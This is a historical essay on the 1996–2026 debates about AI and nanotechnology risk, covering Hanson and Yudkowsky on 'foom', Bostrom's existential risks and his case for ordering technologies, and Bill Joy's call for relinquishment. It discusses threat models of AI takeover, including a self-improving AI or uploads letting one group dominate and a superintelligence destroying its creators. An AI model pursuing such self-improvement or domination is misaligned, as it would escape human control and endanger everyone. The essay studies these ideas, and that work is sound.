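Vinge agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology would not produce a singularity without superintelligence, because design problems would become too complex and progress would level off. He still expected the change to be extremely fast if it came, but he wrote that a slow change would be much safer and that he hoped for one. He most feared an arms race in which two states would spy on each other's programmes and take growing risks in the final hours.

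### Whether one group could do without the rest of the world

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) objected to the belief that much faster economic growth could happen inside one small group, though he did not think such growth was a crazy idea in itself. The world economy had doubled about every 200,000 years before farming, every 1,000 years before industry and every 15 years in the past century. Another change of that size would bring the doubling time down to between one and three months. But Hanson argued that wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour, and that futurists kept imagining colonies, factories and programs that could manage alone, perhaps because human minds evolved in small, self-sufficient tribes.

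Hanson's main example was "genie nanotech", a factory the size of a refrigerator that can make almost anything, including another factory. He put all manufacturing at about 15 percent of output, and the machines and buildings used for it at about 5 percent. He wrote that control over atoms would directly cheapen only the machines and buildings, so making them free would save about 5 percent of output, roughly one year's growth if the economy doubles every 15 years. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, the factory would have to handle its own quality control, waste and errors, which would take AI far beyond anything available in 1999.

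The 5 percent figure is a fair estimate of what cheaper machines would save in the existing economy, but it leaves out the things nobody can afford now that people would surely make with machines that double in number every few days. Hanson's point about automation still holds. A self-copying factory would have to automate much of the work that now requires human judgement, so it depends on progress in AI as well as chemistry.

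Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught AI theorist, was among those arguing with him on the list. In *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, Yudkowsky (1999) partly agreed. He expected a sudden takeover to require a country or a very large laboratory. He thought a small laboratory could manage it only if AI could already do much of the design work when the first assembler appeared. Yudkowsky thus made Drexler's loop between assemblers and automated design a condition for a single group's success.

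### The first nanofactory as a model, 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November and December 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky, who had welcomed the singularity in 1998, now feared that the first self-improving AI would destroy the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains their posts. They used "foom" to mean a sudden explosion in ability.

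Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to secretly use its tools to improve those same tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince someone to invest in it. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse to the public for the first time, along with linked text and video conferencing. The team understood the future of computing earlier than almost anyone, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones.

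In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied that Engelbart had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and could not improve either, whereas a nanofactory could build its own parts and solar cells. He guessed that the owner of a modern computer sent back to 1950 could not conquer the world with it, because nobody there could make more, but that the owner of a nanofactory with a library of designs might be able to.

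Yudkowsky then argued against his own example. If a hundred groups were working on self-copying machines and one succeeded a week early, that group could make enormous numbers of them before anyone else had any, but it would still need designs for weapons or surveillance. Self-copying also comes in degrees. Machines might first make 25 percent of their own parts, then 50, 90 and 99 percent, and rivals would be close behind at each stage. He thought Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* were cautious except about debugging. There, Drexler assumed that any broken part fails at once, visibly and without side effects. For these reasons Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, with no country far ahead.

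His answer changed when he considered uploads, or copied brains run on computers. Suppose nanocomputers are already common, and one team gets uploads to do useful research a day before its rivals. Running 10,000 times faster than people, the uploads do more than a year's work in the first hour. If they use that work to become ten times faster, they do over eleven years' work in the second hour. Even a fifty-minute lead would give the team almost a year of extra work.

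Hanson asked whether this scenario assumed factories that could double in much less than a day. Yudkowsky said it did not, because a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of power would be enough to start with. The uploads would be improving software on existing hardware. The scenario therefore depends on whether the uploads keep improving at that pace, the question Hanson had raised about the engineer in 1998.

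### A worked example

If two groups' production capacity grows at the same rate and one group starts earlier, the leader's capacity is 2^(L/D) times the follower's, where L is the lead and D is the doubling time. The table gives this ratio.

| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.4 percent more | 1 percent more | 5 percent more |
| 1 year | 6 percent more | 19 percent more | 2 times |
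| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 1 week | 20 times | about 8,000 times | growth runs out of materials first |

A nanofactory project could be far ahead of its rival and still have little total capacity. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, and a one-kilogram nanofactory would need 41 doublings to reach that mass. This would take almost three and a half years at one doubling a month, or six weeks at one doubling a day. At the monthly rate, a project three months ahead of its rival would have eight times the rival's capacity throughout, but everyone else would have years to respond.

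Trade can shrink the leader's advantage, both because the leader may depend on outside suppliers and because its design may spread. Suppose the leader's factories double in number every month and make everything they need except one kind of chip, and suppliers can at first provide enough chips for ten times as many factories as the leader has. The leader can double a little over three times, and then can grow only as fast as the chip supply. If that supply doubles once a year, a three-month lead eventually leaves the leader 19 percent larger than the follower instead of eight times as large. If chips are not a limit but the follower can buy or steal a working design one month after the leader's first success, the three-month lead shrinks to one month, and the leader is only twice as large.

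Most of the disagreement in 2008 was about these two conditions. Hanson thought that highly automated factories might still specialise and send each other parts, as factories do now. Yudkowsky pointed out that a typical computer does its own calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors. He thought that sharing would probably keep any one group from dominating with nanotechnology, but not with AI, because AI projects had little in common and could not easily use each other's discoveries. Hanson wanted a much better argument before he would treat AI as so different from every earlier technology. He also warned that if enough people expect the winner to take everything, they will stop sharing and bring about that outcome.

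### Signs to watch for, and the record to 2026

Vinge was the most specific about evidence. In his 1998 replies, he said that repeated failures of large software systems would count against a singularity, and he offered a mock law that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Signs in favour would be lasting unemployment caused by technology, research groups that no longer run short of scientists, and powerful systems that people grow by unpredictable, biological methods instead of engineering them step by step. Hanson's argument implies looking instead for a technology whose progress depends mainly on itself, so that a small group can keep advancing without everyone else. In 1999 he wrote that the world had not yet seen one. Yudkowsky thought much depended on whether rival AI projects could share what they learned.

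AI has spread in 2025 and 2026 much as Hanson expected. Several American and Chinese companies offer models of similar ability, and when one model gains a new ability, others usually match it within months. Most of these companies use variants of a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and they can train a model partly on the output of a competitor's. AI projects therefore share far more than Yudkowsky thought they would. No AI company makes everything it needs. Nearly all rely on chips from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, and on power stations that take years to build. The world economy still grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it roughly every 23 years.

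Vinge was right about the methods, since developers train today's systems instead of programming them line by line. Lasting mass unemployment has not appeared. But the feedback that he and Yudkowsky described has started, because AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them and do a growing share of the research. People still direct that research, so nobody has seen how fast it would go without them. The companies are now a few months apart, a gap that matters little if their research ability doubles every few years but would matter far more if it began to double every month.

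## Whether AI or nanotechnology should come first, 1996 to 2014

The writers who linked the two technologies expected each to help produce the other. Automated engineers would design assemblers, and assemblers would build computers powerful enough for AI. If either could come first, people might be able to influence the order, and one order might be safer than the other. Yudkowsky was among the first to base a plan of action on which should come first. Almost ten years before his debate with Hanson, he wanted self-improving AI as soon as possible, largely because he expected nanotechnology to kill everyone.

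### Nanotechnology as a deadline

Yudkowsky wanted to reach the Singularity quickly before he began to worry about nanotechnology. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library, reading that history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down, and deciding on the spot how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, when he was 17, he announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity" in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay offered "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life.

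By January 1999 Yudkowsky had a second reason. He called nanotechnology "a wild card" on the Extropians' mailing list and said its first applications would be entirely destructive. He expected researchers at Foresight, or at Zyvex, a company set up to develop assemblers, to naively publish their results, after which someone would reduce the Earth to gray goo. Another member, Billy Brown, replied that the people at Foresight had thought a good deal about how to avoid that.

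In March 1999 Yudkowsky estimated that a self-improving AI would most realistically arrive in 2020 and that a war fought with nanotechnology would break out before 2015, so the AI would come at least five years too late. He put humanity's chance of survival at 30 percent or less. A list member who signed himself den Otter concluded instead from the same figures that people like them needed a spacecraft.

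On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky released a book-length plan. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," wrote Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*. For each technology, he estimated when it would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first:

- Nanotechnology had a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. He had put the midpoint at 2012 but now thought it might be 2010 or earlier.
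- AI would arrive in about 2020.
- Uploading would arrive in about 2040.

He thought uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and saw no way to close that gap. He put AI only ten years behind, and thought money and volunteers could speed up programming more easily than brain scanning. He therefore set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. He considered EURISKO the best existing example. Under his plan, volunteers would write the core of the program, companies would pay for improvements because it helped them write software, and about $100,000 would be enough to begin.

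The 2010 deadline had a weak basis. Yudkowsky had interpolated it from experts' guesses, including one by Drexler, who in 1995 expected nanotechnology in 2015. In an invitation of February 2000, the Foresight Institute expected "strong" nanotechnology within one to three decades, so 2010 was at the early end even for enthusiasts. Yudkowsky also admitted that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what it could do at each, and that he found it hard to imagine how the disaster would unfold.

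He also planned for missing the deadline. Engineers could design self-sufficient space stations in advance, so that some people would survive a war. He thought it would be more effective still to write a crude seed AI in advance and run it on nanocomputers as soon as anyone could buy them. The program would compensate for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities, as chess computers do. He expected nanocomputers to be among the first products of nanotechnology, so superintelligence might follow almost immediately. This plan applied Drexler's idea of design-ahead to AI, and it would have left very little time to check whether the AI was safe.

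### The Foresight gatherings and the Singularity Institute

The Foresight Institute held regular Gatherings for its Senior Associates, members who had pledged five years of support, and called the one on 19–21 May 2000 "Confronting Singularity". The announcement that Grigg forwarded in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute* (2000) lists Drexler, Minsky and Joy among the participants. *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (Foresight Institute, 2000) describes a session on the risks of "run-away AI". The session's leader, Peter Voss, asked people to assume that human-level AI would probably arrive within 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident, and that it could reprogram its own goals.

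Yudkowsky, a Senior Associate, was writing a long paper on how to build a seed AI and hurried to finish it in time for the meeting. On 18 May he said in *SITE* that he would take the paper to Foresight if he managed to print it (Yudkowsky 2000). That same month, Foresight started its blog, Nanodot, to report progress towards atomically precise manufacturing and its other goals. According to the Foresight Institute, the first post was Yudkowsky's announcement, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*.

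Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". That October, the institute guessed that its AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

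The following spring, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* carried Yudkowsky's news that donations were now tax-deductible and a reminder to attend a session on the singularity at that weekend's Gathering. Bostrom spoke at a session of the April 2001 Gathering on the ways humanity might become extinct. He later posted a longer version of his talk on Nanodot, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and suggested that it might become a Foresight white paper.

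Foresight gave the first writers on AI risk an audience, publicity and people to argue with. Its leaders were also interested in the subject. Foresight reported in 2000 that Drexler strongly recommended a paper on machine ethics by J. Storrs Hall, who had discussed a draft at "Confronting Singularity". But none of these records suggests that Foresight founded or funded the Singularity Institute. Foresight wanted to bring about molecular nanotechnology safely, while Yudkowsky wanted to finish building AI before nanotechnology arrived.

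### Bostrom's list of ways the world could end

Bostrom, who was then at Yale, published the finished paper in 2002. An existential risk, wrote Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, is one where a bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He called sudden extinctions "bangs" and ranked them roughly by probability. The first six were:

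1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which people are living without knowing it
4. A badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered disease
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or gray goo

Bostrom ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the risks because, as Drexler and Gubrud had already argued, replicators would be easier to design than defences, hard to regulate and likely to set off an arms race. Like Drexler, he ranked accidents much lower because careful engineering could prevent them.

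Bostrom's example of a badly programmed superintelligence is a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked. Superintelligence was more prominent in the paper than its fourth place suggests, because he also listed it among the "shrieks", in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a small part of what it could have. He offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion and gave no probabilities for individual items, but he thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 percent.

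Bostrom assumed that mature nanotechnology could produce bacteria-sized robots that feed on dirt and copy themselves. If chemistry makes such robots impossible to build, the first and sixth items on his list disappear, and so does much of the reason to care which technology comes first.

### Differential technological development

Like Drexler, Bostrom doubted that bans would work on a technology with large commercial value. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a little cheating does little harm, but with replicators that can live in the wild, he wrote, "even a single breach could be terminal". He therefore did not propose relinquishment, the policy of giving up dangerous research that Joy had called for in 2000.

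Bostrom instead proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive, an approach he called differential technological development. Governments and funders would slow dangerous technologies and speed up useful ones, above all those that protect against other technologies. For biotechnology, that would mean supporting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying the means of making biological weapons. For nanotechnology, it would mean having defences in place before many independent groups can attack.

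This policy requires less of governments than a ban, because a delay of a few years can be valuable even if everyone eventually gets the technology. But someone has to decide which technologies are protective, and many are both protective and dangerous. Bostrom, for example, recommended pursuing surveillance vigorously because it makes rules easier to enforce, but earlier in the same paper he had warned that a misguided world government might use advanced surveillance to hold on to power permanently.

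Bostrom also described a scenario in which a leading laboratory builds an assembler before anyone is ready, when designs for dangerous replicators are already on the internet and other laboratories are close behind. He thought responsible countries would then have to regulate assemblers everywhere until defences were ready, and could rightly attack a country that refused. That policy could fail badly, since a country expecting an attack would have good reason to hide its laboratories or strike first.

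### Why superintelligence might be safer first

Bostrom thought superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence in either order, but that a superintelligence that turned out well could reduce other risks. It could advise on policy and quickly design defences against replicators, which would shorten the dangerous period before those defences were ready. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, and might even make it more dangerous, because cheap nanocomputers would let people build powerful AI sooner and with less understanding of how it worked.

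To see what the argument depends on, suppose superintelligence has a 30 percent chance of destroying humanity when it arrives, and nanotechnology has a 20 percent chance of doing so if no superintelligence exists to prevent it. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

- If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it removes the danger from nanotechnology. Humanity survives with a probability of 70 percent.
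- If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. The probability is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent.

The table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are made up.

| Assumption | Survival if AI comes first | Survival if nanotechnology comes first |
|---|---|---|
| AI is equally risky in either order | 70 percent | 56 percent |
| Nanocomputers raise the later AI risk to 40 percent | 70 percent | 48 percent |
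| Extra time to prepare cuts the later AI risk to 10 percent | 70 percent | 72 percent |
| Hurrying raises the early AI risk to 45 percent | 55 percent | 56 percent |
| Superintelligence does nothing to reduce the nanotechnology risk | 56 percent | 56 percent |

Knowing which technology is more dangerous does not settle which should come first. If AI had a 90 percent chance of killing everyone and nanotechnology only 1 percent, developing AI first would still give a slightly better chance of survival, 10 percent against 9.9, as long as waiting did not make AI any safer. The better order depends on how much the risk from AI would fall during the wait. With the original figures of 30 percent for AI and 20 percent for nanotechnology, the risk from AI would have to fall below 12.5 percent for nanotechnology first to be the better choice. If the risk from nanotechnology were 2 percent, a fall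 to about 28.5 percent would be enough. Someone who doubts that dangerous replicators are possible would therefore prefer a later AI even if waiting made it only slightly safer.

Bostrom allowed one main exception. It might be better for nanotechnology to come first if uploads were a much safer route to superintelligence than AI written from scratch, because nanotechnology would make it much easier to scan brains. Yudkowsky had rejected that route in January 2000, arguing that uploading needs advanced nanotechnology, which would come after nanotechnological weapons, while AI could run on Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM was developing.

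In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated AI as the main danger. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* summarises the book as arguing that true AI might be more dangerous than every earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Bostrom still preferred superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, for the same reason as in 2002. But he now separated risks that build up the longer people stay in a dangerous situation, such as a nuclear standoff, from risks that come with a single transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence. Moving faster reduces the first kind but can increase the second, because it leaves less time to work out how to control the machine. He also thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable, since it would let people build AI by brute force, as Yudkowsky had planned to do in an emergency.

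### Whether anyone could choose the order

In practice, a small group can only make one order slightly more likely, whereas the table presents the order as a choice. Suppose a project raises the chance that AI comes first from 50 to 60 percent but, by hurrying, also raises the risk from an early AI from 30 to 35 percent. With the other figures unchanged, humanity's chance of survival falls from 63 to 61.4 percent, even though AI first is still the better order.

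People also misjudged which technology was closer. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle expected people to build basic replicators long before an AI because replicators are so much simpler. They estimated that a medical robot that repairs cells would need a computer capable of at most 10^9 operations a second, compared with 10^13 to 10^15 for human-level intelligence. But the simpler design did not help engineers, who lacked the tools to make the parts, while AI researchers could buy their chips. Yudkowsky was right that AI would be easier to speed up. AI came first, and nobody had to race to build it before assemblers, which still do not exist in 2026.

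Another objection is that the two risks are not independent, since a careless world would probably handle both technologies badly. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful, with a 10 percent risk from each technology, or careless, with a 30 percent risk from nanotechnology and 50 percent from AI. The average risks are the same as before, but the chance of surviving nanotechnology and then AI is now 58 percent instead of 56. Worlds that survive nanotechnology are more often careful ones, so they do a little better with AI. This narrows the gap but cannot reverse it, because going through nanotechnology first does not make either kind of world safer.

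Another link between the risks would weaken the argument more. A superintelligence might invent nanotechnology itself and so bring that danger forward. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that rapid progress in AI could produce. If people or competing AI systems then misused it, the risk would come after a successful AI, as in the last row of the table. Bostrom's argument needs a superintelligence that has good intentions and can also control how others use its inventions.

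Engineers could design Drexler's active shields in advance, but could not build or test them without assemblers. Researchers, by contrast, can study how to control AI and test their ideas on weaker systems before anyone builds a superintelligence. In 2002 no system was capable enough to make such tests very informative, so it was hard to see the advantage of waiting for systems that were.

Yudkowsky wrote in his plan that the deepest policy questions about the singularity were engineering questions, which engineers should settle without interference from governments or even the institute's own board. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, called the institute's project "a one-sided attempt to develop a device expected to replace human governance". The criticism is fair, because if the argument for haste was wrong, people who had never heard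 of it would have borne most of the risk.

A satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, criticizes the use of made-up probabilities. It starts from an estimate that 10^52 people could live in the future. A project with even a 10^-40 chance of saving them would save 10^12 lives on average, and at $3,000 a life it would deserve $3 quadrillion. The post then asks for $1 million a year to build friendly AI. Bostrom's argument about which technology should come first does not rely on such tiny probabilities, but it does rely on comparing risks that nobody knew how to estimate, and modest changes to the assumed risks reverse its conclusion.

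### From haste to caution

Yudkowsky's haste made more sense given what he believed about intelligence. In March 1999 he wrote that enough superintelligence would lead him and the person he was arguing with to the same truth, whatever ideas they began with. If that holds for machines too, a sufficiently intelligent AI will work out what is right, whoever builds it. In that case, the risk from AI is small, nanotechnology is the main danger, and every year of delay makes things worse. His plan therefore ended with an AI intelligent enough to "decide what to do next".

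According to Timelines, he gave up this belief between 2000 and 2003, when he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He had already begun to work on the problem of goals, and in 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, about how to design a machine that stays benevolent. That work was a precaution while he still thought good values would come with intelligence. Once he stopped believing that, he had reason to fear that an AI finished in a hurry could be as deadly as the war it was supposed to prevent.

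The institute's official purpose changed more slowly. Until 2006 it was to create a self-improving AI. In 2007 the institute added the word "safe" and the aim of building a research community. In 2013 the institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed its purpose to making sure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a good effect. Building such an intelligence came last on its list of activities, to be done only "as necessary", and the institute turned most of its effort to mathematical research on how to make AI safe. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, stated the aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, the event Yudkowsky had once wanted by 2005.

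By then Yudkowsky's nanotechnology deadline was passing, and there had been no nanotechnological war and no one had built an assembler. In 2023 he called for a worldwide halt to the training of more powerful AI systems, and argued that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Bostrom had made much the same argument in 2002 for using force against countries that refused to regulate assemblers.

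## Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as one threat: Bill Joy's essay and the replies, 1999 to 2006

Bill Joy brought the fear of nanotechnology and AI to a much larger audience than the Foresight Institute's Gatherings or the Extropians' mailing list had reached. He was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics endanger humanity in the same way, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He called them GNR and counted AI as part of robotics. He proposed relinquishment, or giving up research on the technologies he judged too dangerous. Within weeks, people who shared much of his view of the future were arguing against him.

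### Kurzweil's three revolutions

Joy's alarm began when he met Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, due out the next year, in which he predicted that people would become nearly immortal by merging with robotic technology. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that people expect the future to change at today's pace, although the pace keeps rising. By his figures, computers become four times as powerful every two years, and the rate of "paradigm shifts", in which a new approach replaces an old one, doubles about every decade. From these trends he concluded that the 21st century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. Counting each decade at the pace reached by its end gives about that number,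 since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) is 20,460 years. Assuming continuous growth instead gives about 14,800 years. The larger problem is that nobody can measure paradigm shifts the way engineers measure chips, because someone has to decide what counts as one.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used Joy's abbreviation, GNR, and described the three fields as overlapping revolutions. Genetics lets people read and rewrite the information in living things. Nanotechnology would give them the same control over physical objects, and robotics, by which he mainly meant AI, would extend it to intelligence. He reasoned that if all three fields are forms of information technology, they should all improve as computers do. He expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

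The record supports Kurzweil on genetics and AI. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 twenty years later, and AI improved as developers trained larger networks on faster chips. Assemblers have shown no similar trend. Kurzweil called nanotechnology "simply the inevitable result of a persistent trend toward miniaturization", but manufacturers make transistors smaller by printing finer patterns with light. An assembler would have to put molecules in chosen places, which is a different skill, so printing can improve for decades without producing one.

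### Joy's argument

Joy had read Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and enjoyed it, and at Foresight's 1989 conference he said that scientists could not ignore the ethical issues. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon. In the summer of 1999 one of them, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical. Joy reread Drexler's book, was dismayed at how little he remembered of the chapters on danger, and decided that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years.

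That inference was poor. A molecule that works as a switch does not build anything, and chemists can make many such molecules at once in a flask, without an assembler. By 2020, when the 20 years ended, no one had built an assembler, and computers still ran on silicon.

His main argument does not depend on the date. It has six steps:

1. Engineered organisms, assemblers and intelligent robots can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one replicator can become many.
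2. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and, at least at first, closely guarded information. The GNR technologies require mainly knowledge.
3. Companies develop them for profit, and no clear line separates commercial work from military work.
4. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to do harm that once took a state. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".
5. Defences will not be ready in time, or will be as dangerous as the things they defend against.
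6. People should therefore stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

Joy's argument depends mostly on the fourth step, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten governments can each build a weapon that would end civilisation, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year. The risk is about 0.1 percent a year. Now suppose a million people can build it, and each is a hundred times less likely to use it than a government is. The risk rises to 63 percent a year because there are so many people, even though nearly all of them are harmless. Joy's conclusion therefore depends on how many people could really build and use such a weapon, but he gave no estimate.

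For the fifth step, Joy turned to Drexler's active shield, an automatic defence against dangerous replicators. He thought the shield might attack the living world it was meant to protect, as an immune system can attack its own body. He also thought his career trying to make software reliable had taught him how much people overestimate their ability to design things. Drexler had proposed redundancy and long testing to deal with faulty designs. Joy did not explain why testing would fail, but a shield that acts everywhere at once gives its builders little chance to correct a mistake.

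Joy's worries about AI were different. Kurzweil's book quotes a passage about people who hand more and more decisions to machines until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy read it with some sympathy, then turned the page and found that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with bombs. Joy also quoted Moravec's prediction that robot industries would compete for energy and materials until people could not afford to live. The passage that started Joy worrying does not fit the first step of his argument, because people could become dependent on a single machine that never copied itself.

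### What relinquishment would have required

Joy cited the abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent. The United States had given them up unilaterally, and international treaties banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He did not mention the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. The treaties also ban only weapons, so biologists can still study the same germs to make vaccines. Joy wanted to limit knowledge itself, which would mean giving up much more, because the design for an assembler that makes medicine would also help someone make a weapon.

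Joy accepted that enforcement would be hard. Inspectors would need access to the buildings and computer networks of both companies and government laboratories. Companies would need new legal protection for their secrets before they let inspectors in. Scientists would swear an oath like the one doctors take and report colleagues who broke the rules, even if they suffered greatly for it.

The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) recommended the essay but doubted that such inspections were practical. It also doubted that intelligent robots would appear "in our lifetimes, if at all", and wondered whether a law of nature might stop a machine from being more intelligent than its inventor. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world chess champion in 1997, which none of its designers could have done.

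The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that nobody can judge a technology in advance. He pointed out that people still cannot say whether cars have been good or bad for society, according to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. But Joy only had to judge whether a technology could kill nearly everyone, and people can rule that out for cars without deciding whether cars have been good for society.

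Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits Joy with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, ETC, called for a halt to all nanotechnology research until safety questions were settled. Most of that research was nanoscale science, such as work on coatings and powders, and had nothing to do with replicators. Because the word "nanotechnology" covered both, fear of assemblers led to a campaign against this work as well.

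### Kurzweil and More against a general ban

Kurzweil often defended Joy against people who called the dangers impossible, but disagreed with him about how much research to give up. He argued that abandoning a whole field would deny treatment to millions of sick people and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would be the only experts. Many groups were approaching nanotechnology for different reasons, so a government could not cancel it as a single project.

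Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids particular designs. One rule would ban machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and another would ban machines that carry their own instructions for copying. Merkle had designed an alternative called the broadcast architecture, in which a central computer sends each instruction to the replicators as they need it, so they stop copying if it stops sending. Kurzweil noted that this is impossible for living things, because every cell carries its own DNA. He hoped that nanotechnology might one day replace the DNA in cells with codes sent from outside.

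Rules like these can prevent accidents among people who follow them, but they do little to stop someone who wants to do harm and stores the instructions inside the machine. Against such people, Kurzweil relied on police surveillance and on defences that improve with each attack, as they have against computer viruses. He estimated the damage from viruses at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers, and expected a far stronger response to anything that could kill. But programmers usually write a defence after a virus has infected some machines, and the owners can restore what they lost from a copy, whereas people might not get a second chance to stop a lethal replicator.

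Max More, the founder of the Extropians, was much angrier. He called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling" in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that could make them rich, healthy and well defended, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If the responsible countries alone stopped, he argued, they would disarm themselves. Freitas and Merkle later made the same case in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, writing that attempts to block the research would fail and would mostly slow the people working on defences.

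Drexler had rejected bans in 1986 for much the same reason. The argument is weaker against Joy's proposal, which was an agreement with inspections.

More also disagreed with Joy about values. He described ageing as a slow extinction that kills people one at a time, so people would also die if the technology were delayed. He wrote that relinquishment might be wrong even if it did improve humanity's chances, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". People may take that view of their own lives, but acting on it here would risk the lives of billions who had not agreed to it.

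Max More considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and remarked that AI seemed to get further away with every step towards it. He wanted people to avoid a conflict with intelligent machines by absorbing each advance into their own bodies and organisations. That plan depends on slow progress, or at least on progress in brain-computer interfaces. AI has improved much faster than those interfaces, so people in 2026 mostly deal with it as something separate from themselves.

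### Brown and Duguid on three unlike technologies

John Seely Brown, who directed the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto where Merkle worked, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology at Berkeley, accused Joy of tunnel vision. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy. They argued that Joy had moved in this way from small self-replicating molecules to a species of robots.

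Brown and Duguid expanded their reply a year later in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They recalled R. M. Langer, a Caltech physicist who in 1940 promised uranium power in every home and called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail". In 1974, experts still expected the United States to have 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Protesters, regulators, rival industries and engineering problems had all held the technology back, and a forecaster who looked only at reactors would have missed them.

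They then took Joy's three technologies one at a time:

- Genetic engineering existed, but the public was already restraining it. A company that earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink faced costs of hundreds of millions after it turned up where it should not have been.
- Nanotechnology was almost entirely on the drawing board. Merkle and Drexler had simulated parts, but nobody had a detailed route from the simulations to working systems.
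- Robots could not learn in any significant way, and computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's common sense or command of language.

They have been right about nanotechnology for a quarter of a century, but they were badly wrong about AI. Learning and conversation, which they expected to hold machines back for a long time, became the main strengths of the AI of the 2020s. They also cited a poll at a robotics conference in 2000, where experts rated the chance that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale from zero to five. The warning against easy extrapolation applies to forecasts of slow progress as well as fast, since they had assumed that AI would continue to progress slowly because it had done so in the past.

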